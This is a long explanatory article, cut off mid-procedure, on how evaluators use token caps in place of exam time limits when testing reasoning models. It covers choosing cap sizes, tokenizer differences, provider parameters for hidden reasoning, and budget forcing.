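# Token limits as a substitute for time limits in tests of reasoning models

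## Why evaluators replace the clock with a token limit

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition exam for high-school students in the United States. It has 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, and the organiser, the Mathematical Association of America, allows three hours. Evaluators also use the questions to test language models. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, an entry in a library of ready-made tests on a UK government site, supplies the 30 questions and answers from the two 2026 exams so that a program can put the questions to a model and mark its replies. The evaluator has to decide what limit to set for the model in place of the three hours.

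Some evaluators limit the number of tokens a model can generate instead of the time it can take. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. The evaluators treat the model's accuracy within the limit as the counterpart of a student's score on a timed test.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it states an answer. Some providers hide this working from the user or show only a summary, and the tokens in it are called hidden reasoning tokens. The context window is the most tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle at once. The output limit is the provider's maximum for a single response, and it is often smaller. Test-time compute is the computing used to answer questions rather than to train the model. The token cap is the evaluator's own limit on everything the model generates for a question or a test, including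 hidden reasoning and the answer. Capped accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly within the token cap.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a statistical treatment of such tests, describes a set-up that clearly borrows from timed examinations. The model receives a question and generates text until it completes its response or reaches the token limit. The length of a complete response, in output tokens, is its "completion time". A response can therefore be right, wrong or unfinished, and the score depends on how long the model's working is as well as on whether it leads to the right answer.

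### Speed tests and power tests

Examiners of people have long dealt with the same mixture of speed and ability, and their terms also apply to tests of models. In a pure speed test, every candidate could answer all the questions but nobody has time to finish, so scores differ because some people work faster. In a pure power test, the questions get steadily harder and there is either no time limit or one that lets nearly everyone finish, so scores differ because some people can solve problems that others can't.

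Most real examinations fall somewhere between the two. *Methods for Measuring Speededness* (Cintron, 2021) defines speededness as the extent to which a time limit alters a test taker's performance. Its signs include random guessing, many blank answers and rushed work. One old rule of thumb, still in use, is whether 80% of candidates reach the last question. Under a more demanding criterion, a test is speeded to the extent that extra time would change how candidates rank. By that criterion, a time limit can lower everyone's marks and still do little harm to the comparison between candidates.

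The same 15 AIME questions can serve as a speed test or a power test, depending on the token cap. Suppose that a model with no cap would use 15,000 tokens on the hardest problem it can solve. Under a cap of 200,000 tokens, it has room to finish every problem it is able to solve, so the evaluator has in effect set a power test. Under a cap of 2,000, it fails problems that it could otherwise solve, and a model with terser working may overtake it. A reader can't tell from the phrase "accuracy under a token cap" which kind of test was run.

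*Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (Kyllonen and Zu, 2016) describes one method of scoring human tests in which the analyst chooses a deadline after the test is over and applies it to the recorded response times. A correct answer within the deadline earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Capped accuracy uses the same rule with tokens in place of seconds.

### What is wrong with seconds

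A three-hour time limit would let the same model write more on a faster service. Most evaluators reach a model over a network, and the time between request and answer (the wall-clock time) also depends on the chips the provider uses, how many other customers are waiting, and how the provider groups and schedules their requests. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce 540,000 tokens in three hours. The same model answering the same questions on a service twice as fast would produce 1,080,000.

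Some evaluators subtract the delays. *DecompGym* (2026), a test in which models design optimisation algorithms, reports times that exclude user pauses and waits for scheduling or for the provider's usage limits. This makes the times more comparable, but they no longer match the actual wait and still depend on the speed of the chips.

A model can use fewer tokens and still take longer. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models alone and inside harnesses, which are programs that let a model call tools and work in several steps. On the 2026 AIME questions, Qwen3.5-27B used 24.6% fewer output tokens inside the OpenCode harness than when answering directly, but took 49.6% longer. On a set of science questions, a different model in a different harness used more tokens than when answering directly, but took less time. These times include running the tools as well as the model,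 so they overstate the mismatch to expect when a model simply writes an answer. They still show that tokens and seconds are not interchangeable when tools are involved.

Models also differ in how closely they follow a time instruction. A student can use a clock to decide whether to skip a question, but a language model "has no internal clock" and can only infer the time from what appears in its context (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026, *AgentTime*). Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on a task for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let them check the time throughout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested duration in 63% of its runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. An instruction to spend three hours on a test may therefore shape one model's work closely and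 barely affect another's, even before accounting for differences in the providers' hardware.

### Tokens as time

Evaluators use token limits in place of time limits partly because a model ordinarily generates one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a longer piece of reasoning takes more sequential steps. Limiting tokens should therefore limit the model's time to think, in a sense that doesn't depend on the hardware. A token limit is also easy to reproduce, since a cap of 8,000 tokens is the same whenever and wherever the test is run.

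Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, used token count as a "time proxy" because generation time grows almost in proportion to output length. They built three video games in which the world keeps moving while the model reasons. In the road-crossing game, the cars advance one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. The researchers varied this number from 4,000 to 32,000 to control the time pressure. An agent that planned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 under the loosest setting and 0.05 under the tightest. The token limit penalizes slow deliberation as a clock would, because the situation has changed by the time the model finishes reasoning.

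In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 openly available models on school and competition mathematics under a range of token caps. Unlike the games used by Wen and colleagues, these problems do not change while the model reasons. Sun, Wang and colleagues argue that the accuracies represent the models' actual performance under time constraints, and they motivate the work partly by comparison with people, for whom reasoning to a deadline is an important ability. This comparison requires a stronger assumption than the games do, because running short of tokens must be something like running short of time, whereas the games require only that tokens advance the simulated world at a steady rate.

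The AIME case also shows how easily replacing the clock with a token limit changes the exam. A student has three hours for all 15 questions and may spend 40 minutes on one that looks promising. If an evaluator sends each question separately with its own cap, tokens left over from one question cannot be used on another. A cap on each response also does not fix the total. Zhou and colleagues set the same output limit for every call to a model, but their harnesses made different numbers of calls, so the total allowance differed between systems.

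Whether extra tokens help varies by model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) reports scores on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under rising token limits. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528) kept improving up to the highest limit tried for each, while Qwen3-235B-A22B levelled off at about 48,000 tokens. DeepSeek and Qwen scored higher than the two gpt-oss models at short limits but lower at longer ones. By the criterion of rank, the tests with short limits are therefore speeded, and a single score from either a short or a long limit would be misleading.

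### Brown's proposal

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI who worked on its early reasoning models, developed this observation into a general criticism of benchmarks in an essay and a series of talks in 2026. In an interview for No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said the release of GPT-5.5 prompted the essay. The published scores put GPT-5.5 only a few percentage points ahead of GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks, and people doubted that it was much better. But at maximum settings, GPT-5.4 reasoned for much longer than GPT-5.5. Brown said GPT-5.5 was a substantial improvement when both models did the same amount of reasoning.

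That example warrants some caution because Brown was defending an employer's product. The general point doesn't rely on it, since the programming results also depend on the token allowance.

Brown argues that it would now take too long to let every model run until its score stops rising. With suitable software around them, recent models can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, and Brown cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which scores were still climbing at 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the usual caps on agents changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and the apparent pace of progress.

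The remaining options are to plot the score against the resources the model used, whether tokens, cost or time, or to fix a budget in advance and report the score under it. The SAT and the International Mathematical Olympiad take the second approach, setting the time beforehand without estimating what contestants would have scored with more. Brown (2026) seems to prefer the plot, calling score against compute or time "the right way to eval" in *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course.

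Brown does not settle on one measure of resources, and the same slides and interview give reasons to be wary of time, cost and tokens alike. Reasoning in a single chain is serial, so the wait grows with the length of the chain. Running several attempts in parallel shortens the wait but uses compute less efficiently, so a system that does this would look better on a plot against time than on a plot against cost. Prices also fall, so a fixed sum buys a different test each year. In Brown's example, a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Brown also warned that a developer can easily raise a score by running a model five times and keeping the best response. A token cap on each run would not account for this, so the limit has to cover all five runs together.

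In a note on measures of ability, the independent evaluator METR (2026) says that a score at one fixed budget is adequate if performance has flattened out by then, and less useful if it is still rising. A budget can help when tasks are too easy, because without one the best systems all score near the top. METR adds that both people and models should ideally know their budget and the scoring rule, since someone with a day plans differently from someone with a week, though it considers the size of this effect unclear. To compare how much a person and a model used, the evaluator also has to convert both amounts, such as three hours and 100,000 tokens, into a common unit like dollars.

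### Three claims

Brown's proposal is about comparing models with one another, and for that purpose a stated token budget is clearly better than an unstated one. Treating the budget as a replacement for the examination clock depends on three further claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

The most ambitious reason is that a cap imitates time pressure. A student who is running late hurries, skips questions, guesses and perhaps panics, whereas a model that reaches its cap may stop in the middle of a line, with no sign in its working that a limit was near. Sun and colleagues' interpretation of their scores depends on some real likeness between the two, and a study comparing human response times with models' token counts bears on whether that likeness exists.

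Evaluators also use token limits to keep hardware from affecting the score. Wen and colleagues adopted tokens for "hardware-agnostic evaluation", which is a sound way to make a test repeatable. How useful such a score is to someone who needs an answer in ten seconds is less clear, because that person has to convert the tokens back into seconds on a particular machine. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the link they draw between token budgets and delay does not account for differences in hardware.

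An equal token limit may not put models of different sizes on equal terms. The models in Sun and colleagues' study range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the largest does far more arithmetic per token than the smallest. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same sentence may take more tokens in one model than in another. Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons across models may be unfair for these reasons, and they kept their main experiments to a single model family.

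## Choosing the size of the cap

An evaluator who has decided to cap tokens still needs a number. One way to get it is to take a fixed percentage of each model's context window:

cap = the smallest of f × W, W − P and L

Here f is the chosen fraction and, in tokens, W is the context window, P is the prompt's length and L is the provider's output limit. The formula includes W − P because the prompt and the response share the window, and L because the provider will stop any response longer than L.

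With f at 10%, a model with a window of 128,000 tokens gets a cap of 12,800, one with 200,000 gets 20,000, and one with 1,000,000 gets 100,000. An AIME question is usually no more than a few hundred tokens long, so the prompt makes no difference. The model with the largest window can therefore write nearly eight times as much as the one with the smallest on the same question. In a human exam, that would be like giving one candidate three hours and another more than 23.

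A provider's output limit can lower these figures. If the provider of the million-token model allowed only 64,000 tokens per response, the cap would be 64,000 tokens instead of 10% of the window. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows 131,072 output tokens for a single attempt at a maths or programming problem, but warns that providers' limits can be tighter. Context windows range from 32,000 tokens to a claimed several million, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), and *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that some new models can generate up to a million tokens in one answer.

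### What the context window measures

An evaluator can state the context-fraction rule in one line and apply it to a new model without trial runs. Because the cap grows with the amount of text the model can hold, the rule might suit a test of how well models use their context windows, such as one on very long documents. The AIME doesn't test this, since a 10,000-token solution fits easily in all three windows.

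The main objection is that window size is a poor indicator of how fast or how well a model reasons. Developers and providers choose it based partly on what customers want and partly on what they can afford to serve. *You don't need long context* (2026) estimated that, with a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, the cost of generating a token was 3.6 times higher for a GLM model, 5.6 times higher for Kimi and 7 times higher for Qwen. It also found that models lost little or no accuracy on long tasks when software regularly condensed their context. A provider could therefore offer a smaller window to save memory without making the model reason worse, and the context-fraction rule would still shrink the model's token allowance.

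With open models, whoever runs the model can set the window. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on psychological tests, and ran the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with a window of 12,288 tokens. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) let what appears to be the same model write up to 40,960 tokens on a single question. Ten percent of the window would be 1,229 tokens in the first study and at least 4,096 in the second.

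*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used window size in a more defensible way. It gave each of its 25 models 32,768 tokens for input and output combined, because that fitted the smallest context window among them, so models with larger windows got no extra tokens.

### When a cap creates pressure

However the cap is chosen, it creates pressure only if, on many questions, the model would otherwise use more tokens than the cap allows.

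Models vary a great deal in how many tokens they use without a cap. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with a limit of 256,000 tokens, which in practice constrained none of them. Their average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. A cap of 12,800 would probably let the Gemini model finish most of those questions but cut off the Qwen model on many. Under caps between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, models that used fewer tokens when uncapped tended to lose accuracy more slowly as the cap was lowered. A model's uncapped accuracy was a poorer predictor of how well it kept its accuracy under a cap.

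A pilot run can show where a cap would begin to affect the results. The evaluator gives the model a sample of questions with a very generous cap and records each response's length, whether it ended by itself and whether the answer was right. This need not cost much, because providers charge for the tokens a model generates, not for the size of the cap. The evaluator can then apply lower caps to the records, much as Kyllonen and Zu describe for deadlines on human response times.

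Suppose that a pilot yields 300 responses, that 40 of them are longer than 12,800 tokens, and that 25 of those 40 are correct. If nobody tells the model about the limit and an unfinished response counts as wrong, a cap of 12,800 would lower accuracy by 25/300, or 8.3 percentage points. More generally:

loss of accuracy = share of responses that are correct and longer than the cap

A cap can't lower a model's accuracy by more than the share of responses that are longer than the cap. If that share is 1%, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, so the test is effectively uncapped.

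*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens in one test improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 increased average use by only 2.9 tokens. It left 99.47% of 1,319 answers the same, improved none and made one worse. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, started with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raised it to 32,000 for the full study.

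To choose a cap, an evaluator needs the full distribution of response lengths, not just the average. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) limited several models to 8,192 tokens, including reasoning. On questions about people's preferences, gpt-oss hit the limit more often than Qwen3-Thinking, even though it used far fewer tokens on average. Its response lengths varied much more, and it sometimes got stuck repeating itself. GPT-5 almost never hit the limit, even on the sorting task, where the other models hit it most often.

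A response stuck in a loop will fill any cap, so it isn't evidence that the model needs more tokens. Some evaluators use caps mainly to end such loops. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) set a cap of 2,500 tokens for this purpose, not to imitate an exam's time limit. It chose that number after preliminary trials without a limit, in which successful attempts nearly always finished well before 2,500 tokens and the attempts that ran longer were loops.

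Hou and colleagues didn't base their caps on time either. They allowed 8,192 output tokens for the three models that reason before answering, and 128 for every model on a task that involves judging equations and recalling letters. They also removed the time limits from the human versions of the tests, including the deadline for judging each equation. Only 120 of 366,606 records were technically invalid for any reason, so the caps seem to have had little effect. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* also used a cap of 8,192 but described responses that reached it as "timeouts", so a reader can't tell from the number alone whether an evaluator meant it as a time limit.

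### One number for every model

The simplest alternative to the context-fraction rule is to give every model the same number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists typical published limits of 16,000 tokens for HealthBench (a medical test), 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam (many academic subjects), and 1 million for FrontierMath (very hard maths problems). These limits include both input and output.

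The same cap can constrain one model severely and another hardly at all. *MedPsy* (2026) tested two models with about 4 billion parameters each on medical questions, capping their reasoning at between 300 and 1,500 tokens. The MedPsy model rarely reached caps above 600 tokens. Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached the cap on 99% of responses at 300 tokens and on more than half at 1,500. It also wrote longer final answers under the tighter caps and may have moved some of its reasoning into them, which is a good reason to cap the reasoning and the answer together.

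Unequal pressure isn't a flaw if the evaluator wants concise working to count, just as a short exam favours students who need less time.

The same token cap can allow different amounts of text, because model families use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, measured the number of characters per token for ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The gap between the highest and lowest counts was roughly 20% to 50% on most kinds of text, but 100% on emojis and the digits of pi. The count also varied with the kind of text, and essays averaged about 25% more characters per token than technical papers.

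If one model's reasoning averages four characters per token and another's averages three, a cap of 12,800 tokens allows the first model 51,200 characters and the second 38,400. Setting each model's cap at 10% of its context window doesn't make the allowances equal either. Roberts and colleagues found that models with equal advertised windows could hold different lengths of text.

Tokens contain more characters on average in some models than in others, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. Equal caps allow equal numbers of generation steps but not equal amounts of written reasoning. An evaluator could estimate each model's characters per token and adjust the caps, but this is difficult when the provider hides the reasoning. *Instruction Capacity* points out that the Claude models also have no published tokenizer to check.

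### A percentage of natural length

An evaluator who wants caps to constrain different models about equally can base each cap on the length of that model's own responses. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *DiffAdapt* while testing a method for shortening models' reasoning. They ran each model on each test with a generous cap of about 32,000 tokens, then rounded the length of its longest response to set the full allowance for that model and test. They then measured accuracy at several percentages of the allowance, from 33% to 100%. With their method, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.3% on mathematics at a third of the allowance and 76.8% at the full amount.

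These are percentages of the longest response, which may be much longer than a typical one. The table compares Qwen3-4B's allowances with its average response length in a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues. They also capped responses at 32,000 tokens, and used a prompt that led the model to work step by step.

| Test | Full allowance | Half allowance | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,500 | 750 | 562 |
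| MATH500 (competition maths) | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,662 |
| OlympiadBench | 15,000 | 7,500 | 6,722 |
| AIME 2024 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 10,672 |
| AIME 2025 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 13,733 |

A "50% cap", or half the allowance, was more than twice the average length on MATH500 but only about two-thirds of the average on AIME 2025, so it was much more severe on AIME 2025.

The longest response is also an unstable basis for a cap. It tends to rise as the evaluator collects more responses, and a single loop can determine it. When Liu and colleagues compared settings on MATH500, the longest response was 32,626 tokens under a setting that caused loops on hard questions and 10,208 under the setting they chose. A pilot cap of 32,000 tokens is also not always high enough. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that Kimi K2 Thinking used an average of 29,615 reasoning tokens on a set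 of olympiad problems, so a cap of 32,000 would probably have cut off many of its responses.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R^3-Bench*, based budgets on average token use instead of the maximum. They measured how many tokens each model used on sets of six problems with no budget, then gave it 20% or 80% of its average. They reasoned that one absolute number would put unequal pressure on the models. They left out runs that hit a safety limit, which probably makes some of the averages too low.

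Setting token budgets as a percentage of natural length has a serious drawback for comparing models, because the models that write the most get the most tokens. GPT-5.5 wrote so little in the runs without a budget that its 20% budget for six maths problems was about 230 tokens, or 38 per problem. It solved an average of 0.72 of the six, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 3.78 with its own 20% budget. These results show how well each model performs with a fifth of its normal output, but not which would solve more problems with the same number of tokens.

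A cap set as a percentage of natural length works well for experiments on pressure, while an absolute cap is better for measuring what models can do with a given amount of output. The context-fraction rule works well for neither purpose, because it equalises neither the pressure nor the number of tokens across models.

### Human time and money

The AIME allows three hours, or 12 minutes per question. To turn this into a token cap, the evaluator has to decide how many tokens to allow per minute, and there is no obvious rate. A model that generates 50 tokens a second would produce 36,000 tokens in 12 minutes, but basing the cap on the model's speed would make it depend on hardware again.

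The evaluator could use a human rate instead. Somebody who reasons aloud at 150 words a minute says 1,800 words in 12 minutes. By the common rule of thumb of about 0.75 words per token, that is 2,400 tokens, one-fifteenth of the figure based on the model's speed. Roberts and colleagues consider that rule too simple, but the larger problem is that people do much of their thinking without putting it into words.

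*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* converts the published limits for two software tests from elapsed time or turns into tokens. It measures how many tokens the models it tested had used when those limits would have applied, and treats the results only as reference points.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting tasks, calculates its token cap from a dollar budget. For Grok-4.5, $5 converted to 1,041,660 tokens, and the prompt included this figure. A dollar budget is meaningful to customers, but it buys more tokens from a cheaper model. An evaluator could instead give each model the same amount of computation, which matters most when comparing large models with small ones.

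### One question or the whole paper

The evaluator also has to decide whether the cap covers one question or the whole test. On the 15-question AIME, a cap of 12,800 tokens per question lets a model use up to 192,000 tokens in total, while the same cap on the whole test allows an average of about 853 per question.

Only a cap on the whole exam lets the model divide its tokens among the questions, as a student divides time. But the whole exam may not fit in the context window. Qwen3-4B averages 13,733 tokens per question on AIME 2025, so 15 questions would take about 206,000 tokens, more than a 200,000-token window can hold.

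Fan and colleagues tested how well models divide a single reasoning budget among several questions. They gave seven models prompts containing 5, 10 or 20 competition maths problems, each with a point value. The models mostly worked in the printed order and used fewer tokens on later questions, and the point values had almost no effect. With 20 questions, the five smaller open models did substantial work on only 40% of them on average. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to solve when given each one by itself with up to 40,960 tokens. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but didn't direct it to the questions worth more points.

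The researchers also gave the models each question separately, with an equal share of the exam's token budget. In five-question exams, the models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher with the shared budget than with equal shares. The difference was small with ten questions. With 20, all seven models scored lower with the shared budget, by an average of 5 points.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from six-problem tests. Using records of each model's separate attempts at the problems, they estimated that the best division of the same tokens would have produced an average of 1.16 more correct answers out of six. With the 80% budgets, even an equal split did better than the models' own choices for at least three of the six models. That comparison favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 separate attempts was correct and short enough.

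When a single token cap covers the whole paper, a model's score depends on how it manages its token budget as well as on which problems it can solve, just as a student's exam score depends partly on how they manage their time. An evaluator who wants a counterpart to the exam therefore has good reason to use a whole-paper cap. A cap per question is better for an evaluator who only wants to know which problems a model can solve.

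Putting several questions in one prompt can also change how a model works on each one, even when it has plenty of tokens. Rodionov and colleagues gave five models the same problems alone, in pairs, after a long irrelevant passage from Shakespeare, and after an unrelated question in the same chat. On olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B used an average of 28,771 reasoning tokens and scored 74.5% when it saw each problem alone. In pairs, it used 20,165 tokens per problem and scored 62.4%. After the Shakespeare passage, it used 16,415 tokens and scored 67.8%.

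The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on science questions that followed an unrelated question, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. The researchers examined some models' working on easier maths problems and found that most of the shortening came after the first candidate answer, because the models did less checking. Even when asked for maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b used about half as many tokens after the Shakespeare as it did on the problem alone.

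Wang and colleagues saw less harm when they showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points on average. The models and problems differed from those in *Reasoning Shift*, and five extra problems are probably much shorter than the Shakespeare passages, so the two results may well be compatible.

An evaluator who runs a pilot to choose a cap should use the same prompt format in the pilot as in the test. If the pilot measures natural lengths on single questions but the test puts 15 questions in one prompt, the model may score lower than it did in the pilot even though it stops well short of its cap. The evaluator could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the cap.

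## Enforcing the cap when some of the reasoning is hidden

A cap of 12,800 tokens works as intended only if the provider's limit applies to the same tokens that the evaluator counts. This is harder to check when reasoning is hidden, because the evaluator can't see the text and has to rely on the provider's rules and usage reports.

The pilot for *Wrong and More Confident*, a study built on a graduate economics exam, used the same 8,000-token limit for every model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden reasoning counted against the limit, and the model ran out of tokens before completing its answer on three of six calls. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent's reasoning did not count, so it returned more than 20,000 tokens on some calls without being cut off. Six calls are too few to show how often Gemini would run out, but they show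 that the same setting can impose different caps on different models. Grok's total may also include the work of several agents, which a limit on a single response might not cover.

### Which tokens the limit counts

OpenAI's `max_output_tokens` parameter limits the total of hidden reasoning, the visible answer and some formatting tokens that the user never sees. Anthropic's `max_tokens` also covers thinking and answer together, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes it as a hard cap. Either parameter can therefore enforce a token cap on a single response.

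Thinking can use up the whole limit on Google's models too. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted a usage report from Gemini 2.5 Pro that listed 65,535 thinking tokens and no answer tokens.

These parameters may not cover all the work on a question. When Claude uses tools, each request in the sequence has its own `max_tokens`, so the evaluator must add up the tokens and stop the sequence when the total reaches the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a "pro" mode that does more work per answer, and OpenAI bills for all of it. An evaluator should leave this mode off or confirm that the cap includes the extra work.

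If the documents are unclear, a short trial can show whether the limit counts reasoning. Suppose an evaluator sends a hard problem with a limit of 2,000 tokens, and the usage report shows 9,000 reasoning tokens and a normal finish. Either the limit doesn't count reasoning or the usage report is wrong, and the evaluator shouldn't run the test until they know which.

### Reading the stop reason and the usage report

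The stop reason is a field in the response that shows why the model stopped. If a Claude model reaches the cap, the stop reason is `max_tokens`. OpenAI marks the response as incomplete and gives `max_output_tokens` as the reason. It also gives that reason when the model fills its context window, so the evaluator should check the token count too.

A model can reach the cap before it writes any visible text, in which case the evaluator pays for the hidden reasoning and receives an empty answer. A scoring program that reads only the answer might record this as a refusal or a failure to follow the format, and the evaluator would not learn that the cap caused it.

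A host's token limit may stop a response before it reaches the evaluator's limit. At the time of the economics study, one host for DeepSeek R1 on OpenRouter allowed about 4,000 output tokens and another about 16,000. The same request could finish or stop in the middle of the reasoning, depending on where OpenRouter sent it. The study excluded low-limit hosts for 12 models and retried responses up to twice if they ran out of tokens. Even with the main study's limit of 32,000 tokens, 133 of the 45,600 planned responses were incomplete after the retries, and the author left them unscored.

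Retries made sense there because the author wanted a limit that no model would reach. When the cap replaces a time limit, a retry gives the model an extra attempt, and keeping only the responses that finish favors short ones. The evaluator should retry after a network error or when a host's lower limit stops the response, but not when the model reaches the intended cap.

The usage report gives the token count. OpenAI and Anthropic both list reasoning tokens separately within the output total. Anthropic's count covers the original thinking even if the user sees only a summary, so a count based on the visible words would be too low.

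Usage reports can also be wrong. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ben_B (July 2026) described a response from GPT-5.6 Terra that consisted of a four-character chess move. The usage report listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but a total output of 466,818. Another user, dogleg, ran GPT-5.6 Luna with a cap of 16,384. The model stopped after exactly that many reasoning tokens and gave no answer, yet the reported total was 273,250. The cap had evidently worked, and the total was almost certainly wrong. OpenAI staff passed the users' reports on for investigation.

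This kind of error matters most when an evaluator applies caps to saved records. In another of dogleg's runs, GPT-5.6 Luna finished within a 12,288-token cap after 3,624 reasoning tokens and a four-character answer, but the reported total was 18,124. An evaluator relying on that total would have judged the response to be over the cap. Evaluators can check for this error by comparing the total with the reasoning tokens plus the approximate length of the visible answer.

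For each response, the evaluator should save the cap, the host, the model's settings, the stop reason, both token counts and the answer. The evaluator should also mark every response that reached the cap, even if it contains a correct answer.

### Thinking budgets and effort settings

Until recently, an evaluator could give many closed models a separate allowance for hidden reasoning. On older Claude models, the `budget_tokens` parameter set this allowance. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the company has deprecated the parameter, and models numbered 4.7 or higher reject requests that use it. Even on models that still accept it, the number is a target, not a strict cap.

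Google has made a similar change. For models before Gemini 3, the `thinking_budget` parameter sets an upper limit on thinking tokens. Gemini 3 models have a `thinking_level` parameter, which takes values such as "high", and they return an error if a request specifies both parameters.

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer effort settings, which influence how much a model reasons without fixing the number of tokens. Claude's levels run from low to max, and Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI's levels vary by model, and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept the "none" level, which would turn reasoning off.

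The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as Anthropic says it does on Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. An evaluator who doesn't set the level will also compare Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 at different levels, because Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium.

The effort setting also affects accuracy under a cap. If a model usually needs 15,000 tokens at high effort and 9,000 at medium, it may well score higher at medium under a cap of 12,800, because it finishes more answers. Anthropic advises users whose responses run out of tokens to raise the limit or lower the effort, but an evaluator with a fixed cap can only lower the effort. The evaluator can reasonably use a pilot to choose the best effort level for each model, provided the pilot and the test use different questions.

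### When reasoning leaves no room for the answer

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to stop the model at the limit and score whatever it has written. Because the reasoning and the answer both count toward the cap, a model can do most of the work on a problem and run out of tokens before stating the result.

*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with Qwen3-8B, an open model that can reason before answering or answer directly. On 1,319 school maths problems with a cap of 256 tokens, it scored 87.5% when answering directly and 18.0% when reasoning first. At 512 tokens, the scores were 93.1% and 56.9%. The reasoning mode caught up only at a cap of 2,048, where it used an average of 744 tokens per problem and the direct mode used 153. Direct answers of that length probably contain some working, so the comparison is mostly between short and long working.

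On a set of harder maths problems, MATH-500, the direct mode was still ahead at 2,048 tokens, with 68.4% against 54.8%.

To explain these scores, Nie and colleagues separated the responses that finished from those that didn't:

capped accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × u

F is the share of responses that finish within the cap, a is the accuracy of those responses, and u is the accuracy of the rest. In the reasoning mode at 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished and 99.0% of them were correct. Of the others, 31.8% were correct:

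0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The formula is true by definition, but it is useful for planning because testers can get the numbers from a pilot. When Nie and colleagues predicted accuracy at several caps from random samples of 50 problems, the typical error was about 3.5 percentage points.

The problems the model finished within 512 tokens were probably easier than the rest, so the 99.0% figure doesn't mean that it would have solved nearly all the remaining problems with more tokens.

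An unfinished response could count as correct because the scoring program searched it for a boxed number or a phrase that introduces a final answer. If the program found neither, it took the last number in the text. If Nie and colleagues had marked every unfinished response wrong, the score would have been about 37% instead of 56.9%. An evaluator who uses a hard cut should therefore decide before the test how to score unfinished responses.

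### Forcing an answer before the cap

Forcing an answer avoids an empty response by ending the reasoning early enough to leave room for a result. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a simple method for this called budget forcing. When the model reaches a limit on its thinking tokens, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and can also add the words "Final Answer:". The model then gives its best answer so far.

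Muennighoff and colleagues also used budget forcing to make their model, s1-32B, think longer. When the model tried to finish, the software blocked the end marker and added "Wait". This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, but the gains levelled off, and too many repetitions could send the model into a loop. An evaluator imitating an exam's time limit needs only the upper limit, since students may finish early.

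The limit in *s1* applies to thinking alone. To keep the whole response within a token cap, the evaluator has to subtract the tokens needed for the answer:

reasoning limit = C − A − m

C is the token cap, A is the number of tokens reserved for the answer, and m is the number of tokens that the software inserts. With a cap of 8,000, a reserve of 300 and 10 inserted tokens, the reasoning limit is 7,690. For an AIME question, the procedure is then:

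1. Start the model on the question and count each token as it generates it.
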